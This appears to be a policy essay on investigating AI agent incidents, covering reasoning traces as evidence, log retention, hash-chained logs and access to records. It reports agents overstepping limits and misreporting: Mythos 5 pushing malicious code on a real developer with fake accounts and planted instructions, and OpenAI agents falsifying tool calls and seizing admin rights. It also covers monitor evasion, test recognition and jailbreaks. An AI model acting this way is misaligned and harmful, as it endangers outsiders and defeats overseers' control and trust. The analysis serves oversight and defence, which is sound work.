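When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, the agent's trace was misleading in another way, because it offered an innocent explanation for an attack. The agent's task was to retrieve a flag from a small test network, and AISI had left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. Constantin reported in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) that the instructions mistakenly told the model the intended route was off limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants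 with planted instructions. AISI (2026) said the attack caused no real-world harm.

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. That could have been an honest mistake, and it would have been hard to rule this out from the transcript. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scene for AISI to test this explanation.

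An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet connection generated the results of its tool calls. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

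After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers let it continue the task, it still attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Facts about the target made almost no difference to its behaviour, but a direct order usually stopped it. This is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake about who the target was.

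The model's justifications were also suspiciously one-sided. One, for example, was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although human developers who use Claude have such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model tested, including less capable models from Anthropic. The researchers describe this as motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task. They acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect because they lacked information on how Anthropic had trained the model.

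Models other than Mythos 5 also acted against their own stated judgement. Six of the seven models in the replay frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Models reasoned about real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of their attacking runs, so a monitor that searched traces for such reasoning would miss many attacks. Reading the trace usually helps a monitor, but it may do worse than a monitor that sees only the actions when the trace makes those actions seem justified. Anthropic found that in a similar incident of its own, its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning would have justified what it did. A company could guard against this by scoring each transcript twice, with and without the trace, and having a person review large disagreements.

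Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common such attacks were.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in the traces for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
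| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score in the middle column. The traces suggest that GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might well attack given a better opportunity. This is probably the best argument for letting safety evaluators read traces, because traces reveal a danger before the model has done anything that an action log could show.

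The traces also weaken the evidence that newer models behave better. Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's later models considered this much more often. Models that suspect such a test generally don't attack, so AISI can't say whether the later models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers left it out of the replay because they could not trust its results.

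A saved transcript is not enough to run a replay. AISI needed a working model, its raw traces, the method for condensing its work, and permission to run it without its cybersecurity safeguards. METR's team at OpenAI had no working model, so it could not test the agents' explanations this way.

### Whether outside readers spoil the evidence

The Frontier Model Forum's case against publishing traces depends on the claims that outside readers push companies to train traces to look presentable, and that this training makes the traces less informative. Google's accident is good evidence that the training has this effect. Nobody has shown that outside readers lead companies to do it, and Google's accident was an internal mistake.

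If letting customers read full traces led companies to clean them up, models with open traces should be harder to monitor. Guan and colleagues tested models with open and hidden traces, and their results show no consistent effect of this kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose traces were open, was the hardest to monitor. But Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model, also open, were about as easy to monitor, for the length of their traces, as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, whose traces OpenAI hid from customers. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5 were the easiest to monitor. This is only a rough check, because it compares a handful of models with different training, and the testers work for OpenAI.

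Models might also react to readers. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has published a trace in which a model considered breaking a rule against using code. It considered whether anyone could find out, concluded that its tool calls would reveal the violation, and obeyed. A model could reason similarly about what to write in a trace that it expects outsiders to read. Korbak and colleagues proposed testing whether models can hide malicious reasoning when they know someone is monitoring it. Evaluators could adapt such tests by telling the model that a regulator or journalist will read its trace.

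Supporters of access reply that outsiders could detect cosmetic training. Guan and colleagues provide some evidence for this: they deliberately trained models with rewards that depended on the trace's content, and their tests detected the resulting loss of monitorability. But these were simple attempts, and a company that wanted presentable traces might train for them less directly. Google detected its own problem by comparing solutions with traces over the course of training and then examining a second run. An outsider with transcripts from the finished model could do neither. Guan and colleagues could not test Claude 4 or the recent Gemini models because their developers returned only summaries of the traces.

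The reply therefore works for an evaluator who can read raw traces, run the model and see what the training rewarded, but not for members of the public reading thirty excerpts in a report. Those readers add to the pressure on the company but can't tell whether it has given in. The evaluator may also need to return later. As Cheng pointed out, Gemini 3.1 Pro is exceptionally good at controlling what it writes in its trace, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark did not yet exist.

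The Forum suggests that developers run standard monitorability tests and publish the scores. The public could then see whether traces were becoming less informative without having to read them, and evaluators with deeper access could check the scores. The Forum also does not rule out training methods that reward good reasoning steps, in case these make models safer overall. Requiring companies to disclose any training on traces, rather than banning it, would preserve that option.

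### When a trace counts as evidence

An investigator should start with the raw trace and read it alongside the prompt and the tool calls. The prompt matters because an error in the instructions was part of the explanation in the AISI case. The tool calls show whether the agent did what it wrote about, but the agents in the OpenAI incident falsified some of their calls. Where possible, the investigator should therefore compare the tool calls with records from the systems the agent contacted.

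The company should state in writing whether any reward or penalty depended, even by accident, on the contents of the trace. If one did, fewer mentions of cheating are not evidence of better behaviour until someone has compared the traces with what the model did.

An omission from a reasoning trace is informative only when the agent needed to reason in writing to do what it did. A twenty-step intrusion requires written reasoning, so if the agent's trace never mentions the target, the trace or the record of it is unreliable. An agent can falsely report that it has finished a task without such reasoning, so a trace with no sign of deception doesn't show that the false report was an honest mistake.

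An agent's admissions deserve more weight than its excuses. When an agent writes that it lacks permission and then uses the password anyway, both the trace and the action count against it. If it claims that the target is simulated, an investigator should check that claim against what the agent had seen by then. If the point is important, the investigator should change the relevant fact and run the scenario again, as AISI did. Anthropic's alignment researchers look at how a model behaves in similar runs, or in runs with one element removed, before they decide what its trace means.

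When a model behaves well, the investigator should also check the trace for signs that it thought it was in a test. Such signs make the run weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. If there are none, the investigator should still ask the model what it thinks the exercise is for. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its traces, but when AISI asked, it identified one 45% of the time.

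## Keeping the records and controlling who inside the company reads them

An investigator can make these checks only if the records still exist and nobody has altered them. Both conditions depend on choices the company made long before about what its systems record, when they delete it and who can change it.

### What to record

The text of a conversation is rarely enough to explain what went wrong. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose AI assistant recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank must know which version of the model was running that day, with which instructions and settings, who approved the release, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many companies this information is scattered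 across configuration files, test records and email threads. The paper proposes a single chronological log that includes approvals and exceptions alongside the technical events, with the reasons for them.

Records of agents need more detail. A time and a permanent agent identifier on every step would have saved the investigators at OpenAI much of the work of dating actions and matching messages to agents. Bengio and colleagues include traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. A useful record of each step would also include the model version, the effort setting, the agent's permissions, the raw reasoning trace, and the tool call with its result. Records of training runs also need to include the reward.

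Logs should leave out some sensitive details, such as passwords. In the roofing case, the logging software could replace Tom's password with a label such as "credential 17" before writing the entry. An investigator could still see which login the agent used, but someone who stole the log would not get the password. Such filters miss some sensitive details, so the company should also change any password that an agent has seen without permission.

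Often no single organisation has the whole record. The roofing company knows what it allowed the agent to do, while the AI company has the raw trace and knows exactly which model ran. Ojewale and colleagues suggest using shared identifiers so that an investigator can match one company's entries with another's.

### How long to keep it

The table gives the main retention periods in the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as of late 2025. Companies often revise these terms and can set different ones for particular products or models, so anyone drafting a rule or contract should check the current text.

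| Company | Consumer chats | Business traffic through the API | What the company could keep for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Data it needed for security or legal reasons |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Chats from users who allowed training, up to 5 years; flagged text, up to 2 years; the monitor's scores for flagged text, up to 7 years |
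| Google | 18 months, unless the user chose another period | 55 days | Consumer chats that a human reviewer had seen, up to 3 years |

Zero data retention had exceptions too. OpenAI kept images that its scanner flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers. The case for a further exception is strongest for the most capable models, because their misuse could do the most damage, so a customer should check that its agreement covers the specific model it uses.

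The main argument for deleting records early is that a company can't leak or hand over what it no longer has. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, and agent transcripts can also contain source code and passwords. Each extra month of storage increases what a single break-in would expose and what the other side in a lawsuit can demand. A court can also order a company to preserve chats it had promised to delete.

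Misbehaviour often comes to light late. Anthropic's fourth cybersecurity incident happened in January, but staff didn't find it until August. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on July 20. If it had been deleting its internal records after 30 days, it would have lost everything from before June 20, including any record of the message board that an internal team had noticed in late May. AISI counts working out afterwards what happened in an incident as part of oversight, along with tracking agents while they work.

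Misuse by customers can also be slow. Someone might ask one innocent-looking question a week for six months, each a small step towards a weapon. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would never have more than five of those roughly 26 questions at once.

These arguments apply to different records. The Anthropic and OpenAI incidents both came from the companies' own testing, which produces little personal data, so a company can keep those transcripts for years with little risk to anyone's privacy, as long as it guards the attack techniques in them. Customer chats are far more private, and most will never matter to an investigator. A single legal retention period for all AI records would probably be too short for the test transcripts or too long for the chats.

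For customer chats, a common compromise is to delete ordinary traffic quickly and keep what a monitor has flagged. The company still keeps many innocent people's chats this way. If a service handles 100 million chats a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, the company will keep 100,000 innocent chats every day. With a two-year limit, it would eventually hold 73 million of them. The compromise also fails when the monitor misses misuse, because the company may delete the chat before a better monitor is available to check it.

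A company can reduce this problem by keeping the monitor's scores after it deletes the text. An account with 26 middling scores in six months might deserve a closer look, even if no single chat triggered an alarm. But with the text gone, neither the user nor the company can check whether the scores were right. Old scores are a reasonable basis for watching an account more closely, but a poor one for closing it or reporting its owner to the police.

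### The Justice Department's memorandum

On December 3, 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on the compliance programs of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Compliance programs are the internal systems companies use to prevent and detect lawbreaking. Prosecutors consider the quality of a company's program when deciding whether to bring charges.

The guidance is a nine-page memorandum from Attorney General Todd Blanche. It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", a term President Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt in September. The definition is broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools, according to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. The roofing company's bookkeeping agent would very likely count.

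Blanche told prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people instructed, decided and did, what warnings they had, and what the AI system did. He suggested they ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began. The memorandum gives zero data retention as an example of a choice prosecutors should examine, by asking whether it was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence.

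Zero data retention remains legal. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the DOJ memorandum creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. Companies still face indirect pressure to keep records. Prosecutors can give a company under investigation more credit for its compliance program if it detected a problem early enough to fix and report it, which it would struggle to do without records.

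A company that uses AI to draft advertisements should find zero data retention easy to defend. If its agent pays suppliers, though, it would be wise to keep its own log of prompts, tool calls and approvals. It should also save any encrypted reasoning traces it receives, because the provider may be able to decrypt them for an investigator if it still has the keys. The contract should specify how long the provider will keep those keys.

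Companies may worry that a detailed log will mainly help prosecutors. The memorandum partly addresses this. Even if prosecutors judge a company's controls deficient, that does not necessarily prove the state of mind that most offences require, although there are exceptions, such as the Bank Secrecy Act. This does little to reassure companies about private lawsuits, in which the same log could be damaging.

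It is still unclear how prosecutors will treat a company that deleted records to comply with a privacy law, and Robinson lists this among the points to watch. A company can help its case by writing down why it chose a retention period when it makes the choice, because an explanation produced after a subpoena arrives will be much less convincing.

### How a tamper-evident log works

Prosecutors also need to know that nobody has edited the records. Ojewale and colleagues recommend a store where software can add entries but nobody can change an old one unnoticed. A hash chain is the usual way to make such changes visible.

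A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one character changes the hash. With a good hash function, finding a second text with the same hash would take impractically long.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. The roofing run might look like this, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones.

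| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bookkeeper asks about the two payments | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | The agent queries the payments database | 7c1e | b04d |
| 3 | The agent logs in with credential 17 | b04d | 91fa |
| 4 | The agent gives its final answer | 91fa | 3d28 |

If an employee later changes entry 3 to "The agent asks for permission to log in", anyone who recalculates its hash will get a different code, say 58ac. Entry 4 still contains the original code, 91fa, so the two don't match and the checker knows where to look.

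The employee could try to hide the change by recalculating entry 4 and everything after it. A computer can do this quickly, so a hash chain offers little protection if one person controls all of it. The company therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone the employee can't influence, such as an outside auditor. If the auditor received 3d28 on the day of the run and the chain now gives a different hash for entry 4, someone has rewritten the log. The same comparison shows whether someone has deleted entries from the end. Entries written since the last hash was sent remain vulnerable, so if the company sends one every hour, at most about the last hour of entries can be changed undetected.

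Investigators at OpenAI could not determine whether agents had edited their message board before the company copied it. If OpenAI had logged each message in a hash chain as it arrived and stored the hashes elsewhere, the investigators could have compared the copy with the log to find out.

Removing an entry from a hash chain would break it, so the company hashes each text separately and builds the chain from those hashes. It can then delete the text of a private chat, keep the hash and still verify the rest of the log. Someone could work out a short deleted text, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility until one matched. To prevent this, the software adds a long random number to each text before hashing it, and deletes that number along with the text.

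A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false when the software wrote it. It would have preserved the tool calls that the agents at OpenAI falsified. It also can't restore an event that the software never logged. To catch either problem, an investigator has to compare the log with other systems' records, so those systems need to keep logs too. In the roofing case, the database could keep its own list of logins. If that list shows a login at 10:42 and the transcript doesn't, the transcript is incomplete or false.

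### Protecting the logging system from the agents

Companies have long had to worry about employees tampering with logs, and now they have to consider AI agents too. METR has argued that current practice is too trusting. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) observes that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. Recent incidents were much easier to notice because they left plenty of evidence in reasoning traces and logs. But those records are useful only if the agent can't interfere with them.

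That observation may be too reassuring, because a successful cover-up would not appear among the known incidents. This strengthens the case for Rein's recommendations. The first is to treat everything an agent produces, including its reasoning, as untrusted input. A monitor is usually a language model, so an agent could use its transcript to tell the monitor that staff have approved the run. It could also hide code in a tool result, and that code might run when a reviewer opens the transcript in a web browser. The monitor's instructions and the viewing software have to guard against these attacks.

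Rein also wants companies to treat the systems that record and display transcripts as security-critical infrastructure. The log should be on separate machines, with logins that no agent handles. The agent's software should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and staff should get an alert if entries stop arriving. Some agents at OpenAI became administrators, and after that a log on the same systems would have offered little protection.

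Outside testers have found vulnerabilities in the internal monitoring systems of even the largest AI companies. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's misalignment monitoring and also found a number of vulnerabilities.

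### Who may open a record

Even with strong protection against agents, an employee could still look up an ex-partner's chats. A company can limit this by having automated monitors read the records first and letting people open only the ones they need. In one OpenAI case that Rein links to, an agent used DNS, the internet's address directory, to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the run within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after that, a delay that evidently didn't come from reading the record.

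A human reviewer seldom needs the whole record. In the roofing case, the reviewer has to see the login and the agent's remark about permission, but not Tom's surgery or the bookkeeper's name. The company could show the flagged passage first, with the account data hidden, and require a written reason before the reviewer can see more. Reviewers wouldn't be able to search for a person by name. If someone has to contact the customer, a different employee, who can't see the chats, could look up the account. An emergency, such as a threat to someone's life, would need a faster route with a check afterwards.

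The system should record every lookup in a tamper-evident log that reviewers can't edit, noting who read which record, when and why, and whether they copied it. The log will deter snooping only if someone reads it, ideally someone who doesn't report to the reviewers' manager. Warning signs include lookups with no matching alert and repeated lookups of the same account.

The lookup log also has to cover transcripts read by AI models. In Anthropic's search for further incidents, Claude reviewed far more transcripts than any employee could open. An employee who can question a model with that access could learn what a customer wrote without opening the chat. The log should therefore include employees' questions to the model and its answers.

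### The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

Some companies also pay outsiders to read customers' chats for reasons that have little to do with safety. The news site 404 Media first reported that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating the replies, under the codename Project Lily (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*).

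The contractors don't see usernames, but above the prompt they can see a summary of ChatGPT's memory of the user, which sometimes includes past uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. OpenAI says that a model called Privacy Filter first removes personal information. It also warns that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. Even with names removed from the roofing conversation, a contractor from the same town might recognise the company from the detail that its payment approver is at home after surgery.

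404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer before publication but later pointed to a help page. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action. They allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy and that third-party companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

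OpenAI had already set out a likely defence in an earlier privacy suit. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reported in August that the company argued the plaintiff had agreed to its terms of use and privacy policy, which tell users that it may disclose their prompts to third parties. This defence may well succeed in an American court. But a user could easily assume that the third party is a cloud storage provider rather than a stranger grading the conversation.

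The defence looks weaker in Europe. Constantin cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that a company must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify them. On that reading, removing usernames doesn't excuse OpenAI from telling users about the contractors. The ruling concerned a different organisation, so a court would still have to apply it to OpenAI's notices.

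Google and Anthropic also use human reviewers. Google states in Gemini that people review some saved chats. Anthropic told reporters that it reviews chats only from users who have opted in, and that it removes account identifiers first. Asking permission makes sense for rating replies, because a company can learn what makes a good answer from the users who agree. It would not work for detecting misuse, since anyone planning an attack would refuse. The rules should therefore treat the two purposes separately, and a user's consent to one should not give staff working on the other access to the chat.

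### Studying chats without opening them

Companies can answer many questions about how people use a model without anyone reading individual chats. In December 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio that does this. A model reads each conversation and notes a few features, such as the topic, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a short description of each group. The system drops groups with too few users and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see how many people wanted help with a task such as debugging a website, but not what any of them wrote.

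This method can also reveal misuse that is invisible in a single chat. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Each request looked harmless, but together they stood out as a group. To shut down such a network, staff have to trace the group back to the accounts, and the rules for human review should apply at that point.

The minimum group size that protects privacy also limits what the method can find. If a company hides every group with fewer than 1,000 users, a group of twenty people planning an attack won't appear in the results. Lowering the minimum to ten could reveal them, but it could also reveal the patients of a small clinic who all ask about the same rare disease.

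## Sorting records by the harm their release could do

If the clinic patients' chats leaked, the patients would suffer most. A leaked transcript of a cyberattack could hurt anyone who runs the software it targeted, including people who have never used an AI model. Before a company decides who may read a record, it has to work out what a reader could do with it and how long the danger will last.

### How a record becomes an attack plan

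When an agent breaks into a system, its transcript shows the flaw it used, its commands in order, the results and the failed attempts. Human intruders rarely leave a record this complete. Knowing which attempts failed could save the next attacker a lot of time.

In the Hugging Face incident, agents used one another's records to carry out attacks. Early on July 9, one agent posted an access key and a "full exploitation recipe" for a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, according to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report. Five hours later, agents ran their own code in that application for the first time. The timeline doesn't prove that they followed the recipe, but the link is clearer in other cases. For example, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol took a Hugging Face credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

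On July 19, six days after the attack ended, a different OpenAI model found key material and code for forging logins that earlier agents had left in storage anyone could read without logging in. It used them to make itself an administrator. Someone with a strong model that lacks safeguards may therefore need little skill to exploit such a record, because the model can carry out the steps.

When a customer misuses a model, the prompt is often the most reusable part of the record. If someone gets a model to help with an attack, the log contains the wording that worked, which another person can try against a different target. Deleting the model's answer would leave that wording in the log.

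Records of what a monitor missed are dangerous for a similar reason. One missed transcript reveals little, but several hundred with their scores could show which kinds of request the monitor handles badly. Some adversaries already study defences systematically. A 2026 joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, describes companies that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks them and check the answers they get for signs of countermeasures. Those companies want to copy models, but someone planning an attack could use the same methods.

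### Dangerous reasoning behind a safe answer

If a user asks how to make a virus spread more easily, a model might work out part of the answer in its trace before refusing. A company that sorted its records by final answer would misfile this one as harmless, even though the trace is unsafe to publish.

*ReasoningShield* (2025), a study of tools for moderating traces, describes cases where a model reasons unsafely but answers safely as rare, and attributes them to the model's ability to reconsider. Even so, if one refusal in 10,000 followed a dangerous trace, a release of a million refusals would include about 100 such traces.

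Dangerous material may also be hard to remove from a trace. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in traces, describes how a model can respond to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its safety training. Before producing any openly harmful output, the model may suppress its initial tendency to refuse, generate justifications for helping and break the task into workable steps. Some models turn abruptly to harmful planning, in a passage that a reviewer could probably remove cleanly. Others shift gradually, so the harmful material may be spread through the whole trace.

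Automated tools are not yet good at this job. *TRACE* (2026) collected responses from four reasoning models to each prompt, labelled the prompt, trace and answer separately, and marked the passages that justified each label. It then tested 18 guardrail models, which are built to detect unsafe content. They were substantially worse at judging traces than prompts or answers, and they struggled to identify the relevant passages. The second weakness is a serious problem for redaction, because if a tool can detect that a trace is dangerous but can't locate the dangerous passages, the company has to withhold the whole trace or pay a specialist to read it.

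### Leaks of stored chats

Companies have leaked stored chats through ordinary mistakes. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it.

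Neither leak required a dishonest employee or an attack on encryption. Companies should therefore sort records when they store them, before anyone asks for access. If the virus trace is in the same database as millions of ordinary chats, one wrong setting could expose it along with the chats.

### Why competitors want raw traces

In distillation, a trace shows the student model how to break up a problem, check a step and recover from a wrong turn, which a final answer alone does not. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports on an OpenAI experiment in which students trained on exact traces outperformed students trained on high-level summaries on coding and defensive security tasks.

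Competitors have worked hard to get this material. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Much of this traffic was meant to collect ordinary outputs, such as code. But DeepSeek also prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's actual traces.

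In September, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the operators of a campaign against its models had manipulated their exchanges with the models to get at the hidden reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were behind part of the campaign, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence for this. In October, Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers at the security firm Xint had found a flaw in the process OpenAI uses to condense long conversations. The flaw let them move traces from one model to another.

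OpenAI has since made extraction much harder. O'Shei reports that in the company's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If the lower rate held outside the tests, a campaign of 16 million attempts would still get about 32,000 traces, so the company also has to detect the campaign and close the accounts behind it.

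Distillation usually takes a lot of text, so the thirty raw excerpts that OpenAI allowed in the public report on the Hugging Face incident would hardly help anyone train a model, even if they revealed something else. The full set of about 1,300 transcripts could help. If they averaged a million tokens each, they would contain 1.3 billion tokens. The US agencies estimate that six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens in total from American models. Much of any transcript is tool results, which are less useful for training a student model, but a company still has good reason to keep such a set on its premises.

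Companies present distillation as both a safety problem and a commercial one. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is a good reason to protect traces of expert hacking, but a weak one for traces of a model reconciling invoices, where the company's interest is mainly commercial. The company may have a right to protect that interest, but it should give that reason on the record's label, because a regulator might overrule a commercial objection and accept a safety one.

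Withholding reasoning traces also creates a safety risk. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the traces and need them to notice when an agent goes wrong, so hiding them lets a failing agent run for longer.

A company that won't hand over sensitive material could offer an auditor more queries or computing power instead. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits, varying the number of queries, the computing power and the auditor's access to the model's internal workings. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for measuring how differently a model treated two groups. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in the model's response to a different input. The simulation did not cover reasoning traces, but it suggests that substitutes for access work less well when the auditor has reason to distrust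 the company.

### What defenders need from the same records

Defenders often need the same details that make a record dangerous. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated the July attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. It used AI to analyze the full log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. The log would have been nearly useless for this work if the commands had been removed.

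Hugging Face first tried models from commercial providers, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, so the attack data and credentials never left the company.

Software makers need details too. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, the software-installation service that they turned into a message board. OpenAI reported the first flaw to the developer, JFrog, on July 6, and later worked with JFrog to reproduce the flaws and test the patches. JFrog would have struggled to do this from a description that left out the steps.

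Even a stolen credential can be evidence. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident. If both had blanked out every credential before comparing their findings, they would have lost this clue, though they had another because Hugging Face also recognised the name of an OpenAI server.

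Companies can keep such clues by replacing each credential with its hash and comparing the hashes. To protect easily guessed passwords, they would have to mix in a secret that only they share before hashing.

These defenders needed the full details quickly, but none of them needed the details to be public. A rule that gives everyone the same redacted version would slow down the people fixing the problem. Users of the affected software usually don't need the attack steps, but they do need to know which product is affected and how to protect themselves until a patch arrives.

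### The withheld cryptography findings

In a joint statement in December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact timelines of discovery. Even a discovery date could let a competitor estimate how capable a model has to be to find the same weaknesses.

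Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for foundational work in cryptography, supports this kind of caution but opposes slowing the research. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it. She also warns that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of AI companies. As the article discloses, she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in demand for them, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

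If others can make the same discovery, secrecy only gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use that time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended. Other organisations can do the same without knowing how the attack works, because the government has told them what to switch to. This makes secrecy easier to justify here than for a software flaw that the developer can't fix without the details.

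Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, so Anthropic could describe both in detail. Restricting access to records of these attacks would be harder to justify than restricting records of attacks on systems in use. Because the hazard depends on where the cryptography is used, it would be a mistake to put all records of cryptographic attacks in the same class.

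Openness also lets other people check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that for an attack like the one on HAWK, researchers can send over the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers keys. Outsiders can't check the December findings this way. An attack's discoverers could still prove that it works by breaking a fresh key made by an outside cryptographer, but only if the attack is fast enough to run in practice. The December attacks may be too slow, since the companies describe the findings as no immediate threat to the public.

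### When the danger ends

A stolen password stops being dangerous once its owner changes it, unless they have also used it elsewhere. The company can restrict the record for a day, revoke the password, and then treat that part of the record as harmless.

The danger from a software flaw can rise when the developer releases a patch, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw before many users have installed the patch. The danger lasts until most users have installed it. On July 19, agents at OpenAI noticed that the machine they were on had a recent, publicly known flaw in the Linux operating system. They fetched an attack program for it, adapted it and took control of the machine. But once a working attack is public, withholding a transcript that contains the same attack achieves very little.

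A mathematical weakness in a cryptographic method can't be patched, and it threatens new messages until everyone has moved to another method. Old messages remain exposed if someone recorded them in encrypted form, so details of the weakness may stay dangerous for as long as those messages are worth reading.

A company closes a gap in a monitor by fixing the monitor and confirming that it catches both the old cases and new variations on them. Traces become less valuable for distillation as freely available models catch up. Dangerous biological information can't be patched and may never become safe to release. Personal data can hurt someone for decades, so it is usually sensible to delete it eventually.

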